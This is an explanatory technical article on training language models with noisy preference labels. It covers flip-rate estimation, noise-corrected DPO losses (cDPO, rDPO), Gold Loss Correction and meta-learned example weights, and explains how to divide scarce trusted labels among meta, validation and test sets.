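# Splitting trusted data for learning, tuning and testing in noise-robust alignment

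## Noisy preference data and the four data splits

In preference training, usually a late stage of building a language model, developers adjust the model using comparative judgements. A person or another model reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. The prompt, the responses and the pick, or label, form a preference pair, and a training run often uses tens of thousands of pairs or more. A fair number of the labels are wrong. Noise-robust alignment methods aim to produce a good model despite these errors, and many of them need a much smaller set of pairs whose labels careful judges have checked. This trusted data is expensive. Developers can use it to measure how often the ordinary labels are wrong, decide which ordinary pairs to believe, choose settings, decide when to stop training, or evaluate the finished model. The trusted budget is the total number of checked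 labels used for all these purposes.

### How a label goes wrong

A noisy label is one that may differ from the label a careful, qualified judge would give. The flip rate ε is the probability that a label marks the wrong response as better.

The simplest cause of noisy preference labels is a mistake. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a user who likes the idea of board games for a date and asks what other activities the assistant would recommend. The annotator preferred a response that offered more board games to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. Distraction or deliberate tampering with the records can produce errors like this. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) starts from those two causes and lets the probability that a label is flipped depend on the content of the pair, instead of using one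 rate for the whole dataset.

Forced choices create a different problem, because annotators of text usually have to pick a winner even when neither response is better. In one pair from Yeh and colleagues, both responses give advice to a would-be burglar. Without a "both are bad" button, the annotator can only choose at random or on some trivial detail. People often declare ties when the interface lets them. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), human annotators called 30.9% of pairs equal when they ranked the two responses, and 40.8% when they rated each response separately. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, and 148 of the 821 judgements were ties. A "flipped" label is hard to define for a tied pair, and the training method *PLC-DPO* (2026) therefore treats each label as clean, flipped or a tie. *How Well Can Preference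 Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses uniform random flips separately from uncertain judgement, where a wrong label becomes more likely as the quality gap between the responses narrows.

Preference data can also be biased, meaning that its errors lean the same way. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that asking the same person twice will not expose this problem, because each annotator can be perfectly consistent while disagreeing with the other. Inconsistent answers can also be biased. When the researchers dropped the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators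 had only added random scatter around the same average, removing them should have left the averages roughly unchanged, apart from the effect of having fewer raters.

### How common wrong labels are

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. Yeh and colleagues had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 of its pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. The majority verdict reversed the original label in 25% of the pairs and was "both are bad" in another 25%. Agreement among the three was only moderate (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Clear mistakes in the original label accounted for 2% of their disagreements, while subjective questions, different criteria and different thresholds accounted for 94%. The correct label is therefore somewhat subjective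 in this dataset, and the 25% reversal rate should not be read as a count of labelling mistakes.

In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) also estimated that about 25% of the labels in this dataset are flipped, but without relabelling any pairs. They trained a model with a loss under which flipped pairs lose their influence, then inferred the share of flips from the probability the trained model assigned to each label. The match is encouraging, but I would not rely on it, because 160 pairs is a small sample and the estimator can underestimate the share of flips.

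 In one of their controlled tests, with 40% of the labels flipped on purpose, the default setting returned an estimate of 24%.

Retesting people is another way to estimate label noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If each person has a fixed true preference and errs independently with probability ε each time, the two choices agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², so 68% agreement corresponds to ε = 0.20. The same formula gives about 0.15 for the strong preferences and 0.29 for the slight ones. Ten people is a very small sample, and these estimates don't capture any bias that a person brings to both sessions.

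These numbers fall within the range that Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, compiled from earlier work. They report that 20–40% of pairs are usually noisy, with rates of 19–37% for human annotators on one benchmark and broadly similar rates for AI judges and reward models (models that score responses). Rates can be much higher on other tasks. In the simulated robotics data used in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human labels contradicted the task's true reward in 55% and 60% of pairs on two datasets, which is worse than chance. A developer therefore can't be very confident that a flip rate measured on another dataset applies to their own.

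The noise rate matters because additional noise does more damage at higher rates. Gao and colleagues corrupted labels at known rates and measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to that of the model before training. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%.

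### What flipped labels do to the DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In words, the loss falls when the model makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen reference copy of the model. For a prompt x with responses a and b, write the model's margin in favour of a as

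u = β · [ log( π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ) − log( π(b|x) / π_ref(b|x) ) ]

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref the probability under the reference copy, and β a positive constant that sets the scale. If the label favours a, the loss on the pair is

L = −log σ(u), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

If the label favours b, the loss is −log σ(−u). The DPO loss is the average over all pairs.

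The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a simple model of judges. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, assumes that a judge prefers a to b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is a hidden reward for each response. The paper then expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities, and the terms that depend only on the prompt cancel. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the result as a likelihood, so minimising the DPO loss means finding the model under which the recorded labels are most probable. Noise is a problem because training fits the model to the recorded labels even when they are wrong.

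Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, work out the consequence for a single pair. Let η be the true probability that the first response is preferred. With clean labels, the expected loss on the pair is

−η log σ(u) − (1 − η) log σ(−u)

Its slope in u is σ(u) − η, which is zero where σ(u) = η, so the best margin is u = log(η/(1−η)). With noisy labels, the calculation is the same except that q, the observed probability that the label favours the first response, replaces η. The best margin is then log(q/(1−q)).

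How far apart η and q lie depends on the flips. In the general case

q = (1 − ε₀) η + ε₁ (1 − η)

where ε₀ is the chance that a label which should favour the first response goes to the second, and ε₁ is the chance of the opposite error. Take equal rates of 25% and a pair with η = 0.9. Then q = 0.70, and the best margin drops from 2.20 to 0.85. With equal rates below one half, the margin shrinks but keeps its sign, so a model that reached this optimum would still rank the responses correctly, only too timidly.

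Unequal noise rates can do more harm by reversing the preference the model learns. Suppose the first response is better but shorter, and annotators tend to favor longer responses, so that η = 0.6, ε₀ = 0.4 and ε₁ = 0.1. Then q = 0.40, and the best margin moves from +0.41 to −0.41. More labels from the same annotators only reinforce the reversed preference.

Developers can counter the shift with a noise-corrected loss or learned example weights, but both require information about the gap between q and η that the noisy labels alone can't provide. An observed 70% could mean that careful judges would split 90 to 10 and 25% of the labels were flipped, or that they would split 70 to 30 and none were flipped. Fujisawa and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a model close to the truth gives flipped labels almost no probability, but that assumption fits badly with pairs on which careful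 judges disagree. Trusted labels provide more direct information about the gap.

The calculation also assumes an ideal limit with unlimited labels for every pair. Real training data usually has one label per pair, and with enough passes over it the model can start to fit individual wrong labels as well as the broad pattern. Im and Li therefore analyse training after a limited number of steps. They prove that when the two kinds of example in their model are well separated and plentiful, the error stays near zero over a wide range of flip rates. With less separation, or a flip rate close to one half, the number of pairs needed to keep the error low rises sharply. Developers therefore have to choose how long to train, and they need data to make that choice.

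### Four splits, four kinds of influence

A split is best defined by what it may influence. The training split is the large, noisy set on which the developer fits the model's parameters. The meta set contains trusted pairs used to estimate the noise or learn example weights, and it affects the parameters only through those estimates or weights.

The clean validation set contains trusted pairs for choosing hyperparameters and the stopping point. A hyperparameter is a setting that the developer fixes before or outside training, such as the learning rate, β or an assumed flip rate. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data. Several of them have a typical hyperparameter, the percentage of suspect pairs to delete or flip, which Yeh and Li varied between 10 and 40. Early stopping means keeping the version of the model that scored best on a validation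 set during training. A developer can also make these choices without trusted labels by using a noisy validation set, which consists of held-out pairs with labels as unreliable as the training labels.

The test set consists of trusted pairs that the developer uses once, after every choice, to report the result.

| Split | Labels | What it may influence |
|---|---|---|
| Training split | Noisy | Model parameters |
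| Meta set | Trusted | Noise estimates or example weights |
| Clean validation set | Trusted | Hyperparameters and stopping point |
| Test set | Trusted | Nothing |

The rule in the last row is the easiest to break without noticing. A developer who compares five settings on the test set and reports the best score has used the test set to make a choice. That score now contains selection bias, the amount by which the best of several measured scores overstates the true quality of the chosen option. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a small-scale example of careful separation. No participant appears in both the training and the test part of a split, and only the training participants' data is used to set the strength of the penalty on large weights and to rescale the input features.

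The trusted pairs in a test set kept clean in this way directly test how well a model ranks two given responses, which is a different skill from writing a good one. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports experiments that flipped a known share of training labels. Plain DPO and a label-smoothing variant had the highest accuracy on a clean test set but the lowest win rates.

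### A running example: 50,000 noisy pairs and 2,000 trusted ones

Suppose a team has 50,000 noisy preference pairs and 2,000 trusted ones. These proportions are realistic, since Fujisawa and colleagues used a curated version of Anthropic-HH with 42,500 training and 2,310 test examples in their experiments. The team drew all its pairs at random from one pool, had crowd workers label them all, and then had qualified judges check 2,000 of them, keeping the crowd's label next to the checked one. The random draw matters because Qu and colleagues' proof that a meta set can correct the shift assumes that, for any given pair, the chance of landing in either set does not depend on the pair's true label.

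If the crowd's flip rate is 25%, about 12,500 of the 50,000 labels are wrong, but the team doesn't know how many or which ones. Adding the 2,000 trusted pairs to the training split would only lower the share of wrong labels from 25% to 24%, which hardly justifies what the judges were paid. The team could instead use the pairs to get a decent estimate of the flip rate, or to train a weighting scheme to recognize which of the 50,000 to discount. It could also use them to choose the learning rate, the filtering threshold and the stopping step, or to measure and report how good the final model is. A pair used for one of these purposes isn't available for the others, so the team has to decide how best to use the 2,000.

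## Estimating how often labels are wrong

Many corrections for label noise need the flip rate ε before training can start. In general, the team can't estimate ε from its 50,000 crowd-labelled pairs alone and keep its 2,000 checked labels for something else, because the same noisy labels fit many different flip rates.

### Why noisy labels fit many flip rates

If every label has the same chance ε of pointing the wrong way, the earlier formula for the crowd's preference q simplifies to

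q = (1 − ε) η + ε (1 − η)

Crowd labels provide evidence about q, but q depends on two unknowns, η and ε. An observed q of 0.70 fits η = 0.70 with ε = 0, η = 0.83 with ε = 0.2, and η = 1 with ε = 0.3. More crowd labels for the pair would let us estimate q more precisely, but they would not help us tell these combinations apart.

The labels do set an upper bound on the flip rate ε. If ε is below one half, q can't exceed 1 − ε, so a pair on which the crowd splits 70 to 30 implies a flip rate of at most 0.3. A 95 to 5 split lowers the bound to 0.05, provided the rate is the same for every pair. *Dual T* and related classification papers address the general problem, with many classes and a matrix of error rates.

 

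*Dual T* (2020) gives the basic result that noisy data can't determine the noise transition matrix without any knowledge of the clean labels. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) describes the range of matrices that remain possible and calls this problem partial identifiability.

Even the restriction to rates below one half is an assumption. Replacing ε by 1 − ε and η by 1 − η leaves q unchanged, so a dataset with 20% of its labels reversed looks exactly like one with 80% reversed and the opposite true preferences. Assuming that annotators are right more often than wrong rules out the second case. This seems safe for ordinary dialogue data, but it would have been false for the simulated robotics data described earlier, where most human labels were wrong.

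### Assumptions that settle the question

One solution is to find examples whose true label is certain, called anchor points in the classification literature. For a preference pair this means η = 1, so q = 1 − ε and the crowd's error rate on that pair is the flip rate. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) describes the usual way to find them without checking any labels. A developer trains a model to predict the noisy labels, then takes the example with the highest predicted probability for each class. If the model's most confident prediction is that 78% of annotators would choose one response, the estimated flip rate is 22%.

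This estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose the true flip rate is 20% but even the clearest pair has η = 0.95. Then q is 0.77 and the method returns 23%. If the model is overconfident and predicts 0.90 where the true probability is 0.80, the method returns 10%. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) lists the method's two requirements as practical obstacles: the model must predict the noisy-label probabilities perfectly, and there must be enough identifiable anchor points.

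A parametric model can also separate ε from η if its assumed form is correct. Suppose the log-odds of the true preference are a linear function of a few known features. Without flips, the crowd's agreement should approach 100% as the quality gap widens. If it levels off at 75%, the remaining 25% must be flips under this model. A large language model, however, can fit almost any curve, including one where careful judges split 75 to 25, so the levelling-off could come from flips or from real disagreement.

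Both approaches become harder when the flip rate varies from pair to pair. According to *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019), rates that depend only on the true class are identifiable under mild conditions, but identifying rates that depend on the individual example requires further assumptions.

Trusted labels replace these assumptions with a measurement of η. The equation for q rearranges to

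1 − 2ε = (q − ½) / (η − ½)

If careful judges choose the longer response in 83% of a group of similar pairs and the crowd chooses it in 70%, their rates are 0.33 and 0.20 above one half. The ratio 0.20/0.33 is about 0.6, which equals 1 − 2ε, so ε is about 0.2. The two kinds of label can be on different pairs, as long as both samples come from the same pool and the flip rate is constant within the group. If the same pairs carry both labels, the team can count disagreements.

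The second label must come from a judge much better than the crowd, which rules out some cheap substitutes. In *PLC-DPO*, an independent reward model disagreed with the dataset's label on 22.9% of 8,000 held-out pairs whose labels had not been deliberately flipped. Those disagreements include the reward model's mistakes and close calls as well as errors in the original labels, so 22.9% is not a flip rate.

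### Gold Loss Correction

*Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) presents an early and influential way to estimate label noise from trusted labels. Its method, Gold Loss Correction, is for classification. It estimates a corruption matrix C, whose entry C_ij is the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j.

1. Train a classifier on the noisy examples, so that it learns to predict which noisy label an input will have.
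2. Run this classifier on the trusted examples of true class i and average its predicted probabilities.
3. Use the average as row i of the matrix, and repeat for every class.
4. Train a new classifier whose output s is meant to be the probability of each true class. For noisy examples, multiply s by the transposed matrix before comparing it with the label. For trusted examples, compare s with the label directly.

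The multiplication in step 4 converts a prediction about the true class into a prediction about the noisy label. The converted prediction can therefore match the noisy label even when the classifier predicts a different true class.

In preference pairs, "first" and "second" are arbitrary positions. If the team shuffles the responses, the two error rates average out and the matrix reduces to a single number. The team can detect a bias towards length by putting the shorter response first in every pair. Suppose that, for three trusted pairs in which the shorter response is better, the first model predicts that the crowd would pick it with probability 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Averaging gives the row (0.6, 0.4), so 40% of such labels go to the longer response. If the row for pairs in which the longer response is better is (0.1, 0.9), only 10% of those labels are wrong. When the two kinds of pair are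 equally common, the overall flip rate is 25%, which doesn't reveal the difference between them.

Averaging predictions does not require noisy labels for the trusted examples, but it assumes that the noisy label is independent of the true label given the input. This holds if every input has one definite true class. The assumption fits contested preferences less well. If careful judges split 80 to 20 and the crowd splits the same way, the method produces a nonzero noise estimate even though the crowd is no worse than the judges.

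Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method by corrupting labels at eleven strengths from 0 to 100%. "Uniform" corruption replaces a label with a random class, which can be the original one, and "flip" corruption changes it to a different class. The table gives the area under the error curve, roughly the average test error over all strengths, for a two-class movie-review dataset (SST) and for photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The "guessed matrix" column shows results for a rival method that searches for likely anchor points without using information about which examples are trusted.

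| Data and corruption | Trusted share | Trusted data only | No correction | Guessed matrix | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, uniform | 5% | 45.4 | 27.5 | 26.5 | 24.2 |
| SST, uniform | 10% | 35.2 | 27.2 | 26.2 | 23.5 |
| SST, uniform | 25% | 26.1 | 26.5 | 25.3 | 21.7 |
| SST, flip | 5% | 45.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 24.9 |
| SST, flip | 10% | 35.2 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 23.5 |
| SST, flip | 25% | 26.1 | 48.7 | 49.0 | 21.7 |
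| SVHN, uniform | 0.1% | 80.4 | 25.5 | 26.2 | 24.4 |
| SVHN, uniform | 1% | 79.7 | 25.5 | 24.2 | 28.1 |
| SVHN, uniform | 5% | 24.3 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 2.8 |
| SVHN, flip | 0.1% | 80.4 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 19.4 |
| SVHN, flip | 1% | 79.7 | 51.0 | 43.9 | 21.7 |
| SVHN, flip | 5% | 24.3 | 51.0 | 43.2 | 2.2 |

The largest gains on SST come from the flip rows, but these include flip rates above one half, where most labels are backwards and a method without trusted labels cannot detect this. With two classes, uniform corruption gives flip rates from 0 to 50%, which is much closer to ordinary preference data. There the gain over no correction is much smaller but still useful, at 3.3 points with 5% trusted data (about 390 examples) and 4.8 points with 25%. On SVHN with uniform corruption and 1% trusted data, the correction did worse than no correction.

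The researchers also replaced the estimated matrix with the true one on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, to see how much a perfect estimate would help. With flip corruption and 5% trusted data, the error fell by only 0.96 percentage points. Gold Loss Correction helped less on real noise than on the artificial flips. With all 50,000 human-checked labels of Clothing1M, a collection of a million shopping images, it reached 80.67% accuracy, compared with 79.03% for the guessed matrix.

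### Putting the flip rate into the DPO loss

With two classes and equal error rates, the corruption matrix contains only ε and 1 − ε. Applied to DPO, the corrected loss of step 4 becomes

L_exact = −log[ (1 − ε) σ(v) + ε σ(−v) ]

where v is the model's margin in favour of the response that the label marks as better. As *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* points out, this is the exact likelihood of the labels under a known flip rate. Two other losses are more common in the preference literature. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, mixes the ordinary loss with the loss for the reversed label:

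L_cDPO = −(1 − ε) log σ(v) − ε log σ(−v)

Robust DPO, or rDPO, subtracts the reversed loss and rescales:

L_rDPO = [ −(1 − ε) log σ(v) + ε log σ(−v) ] / (1 − 2ε)

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduced rDPO and proved that its average loss over random label flips equals the DPO loss on the clean label. Let A be the DPO loss when the label is correct and B the loss when it is reversed. Before dividing by 1 − 2ε, rDPO gives (1 − ε)A − εB if the label is correct, which has probability 1 − ε, and (1 − ε)B − εA if it is flipped, which has probability ε. The B terms cancel in the average, leaving (1 − 2ε)A, and the division then gives A.

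For the earlier pair with η = 0.9, a 25% flip rate and q = 0.70, label noise lowers the best margin under plain DPO from 2.20 to 0.85. cDPO lowers it further, to 0.41, because its target probability is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60. rDPO's target is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) = 0.90, which restores the margin to 2.20. The exact likelihood gives the same margin. cDPO can still discourage overconfidence in individual labels, but it doesn't undo the shift caused by noise. *ROPO* (2024) proves that the best model under cDPO generally changes when noise is added, and notes that rDPO's guarantee holds only if the assumed ε equals the true rate.

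Removing the bias makes the loss more variable. For a pair with true margin u, the standard deviation of the rDPO loss over random flips is √(ε(1 − ε)) · |u| / (1 − 2ε), which is 1.1|u| at a flip rate of 30% and 2.4|u| at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues also show that rDPO adds the constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight of each pair's gradient. A reversed label therefore has a larger effect in the wrong direction than it would under DPO, and the method relies on the more numerous correct labels to outweigh it. Because the added weight does not shrink during training, a flexible model with one label per pair can keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident in every label, including the wrong ones. An loss that is unbiased on average does not prevent this, so it matters a good deal when training stops.

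### Where the assumed rate comes from

rDPO's theory takes ε as known. Chowdhury and colleagues say that in practice they tune it by cross-validation, meaning that they try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data. For Anthropic-HH, whose true noise level they did not know, they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and compared the models' accuracy on a subset of the dataset's test set. That accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model agrees with the dataset's own label, so they made the choice on noisy labels, without any checked ones. The best value was 0.1.

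A value chosen in this way is a hyperparameter that worked well, and it shouldn't be used as an estimate of the noise. The earlier estimates for Anthropic-HH were about 25%. Even if they were correct, a value of 0.1 could do best, because overestimating the rate is more dangerous than underestimating it. The same pair, with q = 0.70 and a true flip rate of 25%, is an example.

| Assumed ε | Probability the model aims for under rDPO | Best margin |
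|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| 0.25 (correct) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | Infinite |
| 0.35 | None possible | Infinite |

Underestimating ε leaves part of the shift in place, so in the worst case the result is plain DPO. Overestimating it can remove the finite optimum, and training then keeps increasing the margin until something else stops it. Pairs on which all careful judges agree are the most vulnerable, because their q is exactly 1 − ε and any overestimate removes the optimum.

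Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* show that correcting for label noise can increase error when no labels are reversed. In that case, DPO's relative error was 0.162, compared with 0.311 for a version of the exact likelihood that assumed a positive flip rate and 0.445 for rDPO. The simulations used small linear models, so the sizes of these differences may not carry over to language models.

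A single rate can also be too high for some pairs and too low for others. If half of the pairs are easy, with a 10% flip rate, and the crowd guesses on the other half, with a 50% flip rate, the average is 30%, which is far from correct for either half. cDPO and rDPO apply the same correction to every pair, but *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates a flip probability for each one. Its loss gives a pair no weight when that probability is one half and can reverse the label when it is higher. Methods that learn example weights from trusted data have a similar aim.

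### A worked estimate from 200 checked pairs

Suppose the team takes 200 of its 2,000 checked pairs and finds that the crowd's label differs from the checked one on 60. The estimated flip rate is 60/200 = 0.30, with a standard error of √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 0.032. The 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.36, which includes the rate of 0.25 assumed earlier.

The uncertainty in this estimate grows when it enters the loss through the factor 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 2.5 at the point estimate but ranges from about 1.9 to 3.7 over the interval. The factor alone doesn't change which model minimises the rDPO loss, but it appears in Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the trained model's error, and its square is roughly the number of noisy pairs rDPO needs to match one clean pair under DPO. By that measure, the 50,000 noisy pairs are equivalent to about 8,000 clean ones at ε = 0.30, and to between about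 3,700 and 13,900 over the interval. Using all 2,000 checked pairs for the estimate would reduce the standard error to 0.010 and narrow the factor's range to between 2.3 and 2.8, but would leave none for anything else.

The count also assumes that the checked label is the only right answer. If two careful judges would themselves disagree on 18% of pairs, as they would if they always split 90 to 10, part of the 30% is legitimate disagreement. Write D for the crowd's disagreement with the checked label and s for the disagreement between two careful judges. If all the judgements are independent, the flip rate that rDPO needs is

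ε = (D − s) / (1 − 2s)

which here gives (0.30 − 0.18)/0.64 = 0.19. The gap between 0.19 and 0.30 is larger than the sampling error, and it lies on the dangerous side. A team with many contestable pairs would do well to have a second careful judge relabel some of the 200, so that it can estimate s as well.

However the team estimates ε, the 200 pairs affect the training loss. If 70 of them had disagreed instead of 60, ε would have been 0.35, every gradient would have had a different weight, and training would have produced a different model. The pairs therefore belong to the meta set, even though the model never trained on them directly. If the team also tested on these pairs, the score would not be independent of the choices that produced the model, though the distortion might be small because each pair has little influence on a single number. The dependence is much stronger under Gold Loss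 Correction, because the final classifier also trains on the trusted examples.

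## Learning example weights from a meta set

A developer can give each noisy pair its own weight instead of assuming one flip rate for every label. Doubtful pairs then contribute less to the training loss. Bilevel reweighting searches for weights such that a model trained on the weighted noisy pairs does well on the trusted pairs in the meta set.

A "bilevel" problem nests one problem inside another. The inner problem is to fit the model for given example weights, and the outer problem is to choose those weights. An exact solution would require training the model to completion for every candidate set of weights, so practical methods alternate between the two problems, taking one small step on each.

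### One round of reweighting

A typical round has five steps.

1. Draw a batch of noisy pairs and compute their weighted loss.
2. Take a trial update, which means computing the parameters the model would have after one training step on that loss.
3. Measure the trial model's loss on a batch of trusted pairs from the meta set.
4. Change the weights in the direction that would have lowered this meta-set loss.
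5. Discard the trial parameters and take the real update with the new weights.

Step 4 depends on gradients. The gradient of a loss lists its slope with respect to each parameter, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on noisy pair i, w_i the weight of that pair, N the number of pairs in the batch and α the learning rate. The trial parameters are

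θ̂ = θ − (α/N) · Σ w_i g_i

Now let d be the gradient of the meta-set loss at θ̂. A small increase in w_i moves the trial parameters further along −g_i, which changes the meta-set loss at the rate −(α/N) · c_i, where

c_i = d · g_i

This coefficient is the dot product of the two gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A positive c_i means that more weight on pair i would lower the meta-set loss, so the weight should go up. For example, a model might have only two parameters and a meta-set gradient of (1, 0).

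| Noisy pair | Gradient | c_i | Effect on the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 1×2 + 0×0 = 2 | Raised |
| B | (−1, 1) | 1×(−1) + 0×1 = −1 | Lowered |
| C | (0, 3) | 1×0 + 0×3 = 0 | Unchanged |

Pair C has the largest gradient, so it would change the model most, but only in a parameter that currently doesn't affect the trusted pairs. Discounting pairs with large gradients would have reduced C's weight and missed B.

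If u is the margin in favour of the first response, the gradient of the DPO loss is −σ(−u)∇u when the label favours that response and σ(u)∇u when it favours the other. Flipping a label therefore reverses the direction of the gradient and the sign of c_i, so if the correct label would raise a pair's weight, the flipped label lowers it. However, the sign of c_i does not reliably identify flipped labels, because the gradient of a correctly labelled pair about tax law can conflict with that of a batch of trusted pairs about cooking.

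### From image labels to preference pairs

This form of the method comes from image classification. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) reset all weights to zero at the start of each batch and took one step on the weights. They then set negative weights to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to one. Pairs A, B and C would get weights of 1, 0 and 0. Training takes about three times as long as usual. Ren and colleagues called their clean examples a validation set, as later papers often do, but here they count as a meta set because they shape the weights.

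Learned weights beat random weights by much more when the label errors all went to one class than when they were spread at random. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, Ren and colleagues first changed 40% of the labels to other classes at random. Ordinary training reached 68.0% accuracy, learned weights with 1,000 clean images reached 86.9%, and random weights, which used no clean images, reached 86.1%. Most of the gain therefore did not come from telling good labels from bad, and Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser, which limits overfitting. When they instead changed 40% of the labels to one particular class, random weights reached only 69.5%, while learned weights reached 86.7% with ten clean images per class.

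A year later, *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaced the temporary weights with a small neural network that takes an example's current training loss and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. The network has a single hidden layer of 100 units and about 300 parameters, which step 4 now adjusts. Each example's c_i pushes the network to give more or less weight to losses of that size, so the evidence accumulates from batch to batch. On data with random label errors, the network learned to give less weight to high-loss examples. On the Clothing1M shopping images, the weight first rose with the loss and then fell, which Shu and colleagues interpret as emphasising hard but informative examples while suppressing probable errors.

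They compared Meta-Weight-Net with Ren and colleagues' method and with Gold Loss Correction, using 1,000 clean images. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped to similar classes, Meta-Weight-Net was the most accurate at 90.3%, compared with 89.7% for Gold Loss Correction and 87.9% for Ren and colleagues' method. With 40% flipped, Gold Loss Correction reached 88.9% and Meta-Weight-Net 87.5%, so learned weights are not always better than a good estimate of the noise.

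A preference-training method called "meta" doesn't necessarily use trusted data. In *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a small network turns the model's DPO score on an existing pair into a weight w. If the system has also generated a new pair for the same prompt, that pair gets the weight 1 − w. Yang and colleagues update the network on recent training batches, and an external reward model labels the new pairs.

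MWN-DPO, which Qu and colleagues built as a comparison method, follows Meta-Weight-Net more closely. Its outer loss is the ordinary DPO loss on trusted pairs. Its weighting network takes as inputs the difference and the sum of the model's implicit rewards for the two responses, where an implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio between the model's probability for a response and the reference copy's. The difference, v, is the margin in favour of the response labelled as preferred. The network chooses a and b for each pair, and the pair's weight is σ(a·v + b). Swapping the preferred and rejected responses reverses the sign of v but leaves the sum unchanged, so v shows whether the model agrees with the label, and the network can use the sum to adjust how much that agreement affects the weight.

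Computing a separate gradient for every pair would be expensive in a language model, so Qu and colleagues approximate c_i by nudging the parameters a little in each direction along d:

c_i ≈ [ ℓ_i(θ + h·d) − ℓ_i(θ − h·d) ] / 2h

Here ℓ_i is the loss on pair i and h is a small number, which they set to 0.003. For pair A, the two nudges change the loss by about +0.006 and −0.006, and dividing the difference of 0.012 by 0.006 gives 2, as before. This requires only two extra evaluations of the loss for the whole batch. They also use LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added parameters, so d is short enough to store.

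### What the recovery theorem proves

In July 2026, Qu and colleagues proved that ideal weights can completely undo the shift that noise causes in DPO. Give weight w₁ to a label that favours the first response and w₂ to a label that favours the second. The best margin for the pair becomes

u = log( q / (1 − q) ) + log( w₁ / w₂ )

The clean optimum is log(η/(1 − η)), so the weights recover it when

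w₁ / w₂ = [ η / (1 − η) ] · [ (1 − q) / q ]

For the earlier pair, with η = 0.9 and q = 0.70, a ratio of 3.86 raises the margin from 0.85 to 2.20. For the pair where length bias reversed the preference, with η = 0.6 and q = 0.40, a ratio of 2.25 moves the margin from −0.41 back to +0.41. A single assumed flip rate couldn't correct both margins.

The proof is that we can produce any margin by choosing the right weight ratio, and the expected loss on trusted labels is lowest at the clean optimum. Weights that minimise this loss must therefore produce the clean optimum.

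This argument doesn't require the noisy labels to carry any information. If the crowd tossed a coin for every pair, so that q = 0.5 everywhere, a ratio of 9 would still give the pair with η = 0.9 its correct margin, but all the information would have come from the trusted data through the weights. A team with that much trusted data could train on it directly. The theorem shows that weights can express the correction, but not that a few hundred trusted pairs are enough to find it. Qu and colleagues describe the result as idealised.

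An ordinary-looking agreement filter can violate the theorem's assumption that selection for the meta set doesn't depend on the true label. Suppose the team records one judge's choice but keeps the pair only if two further judges agree. If each judge independently prefers the first response with probability 0.9, a label for that response survives with probability 0.81 and a label for the other with probability 0.01. Among the surviving labels, 99.9% favour the first response, so the outer loss would push the margin towards about 6.6 instead of 2.2. Every kind of pair must also have some chance of entering the meta set, since otherwise no trusted label can correct it.

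Unlimited data is a bigger assumption. The theorem uses the average loss over the full population of trusted labels, whereas a real meta set is small and usually has one label per pair. If the weights are completely free, minimising the loss on such a set pushes the margin on each trusted pair towards infinity in favour of its recorded label. Nothing then determines the weights for pairs outside the set.

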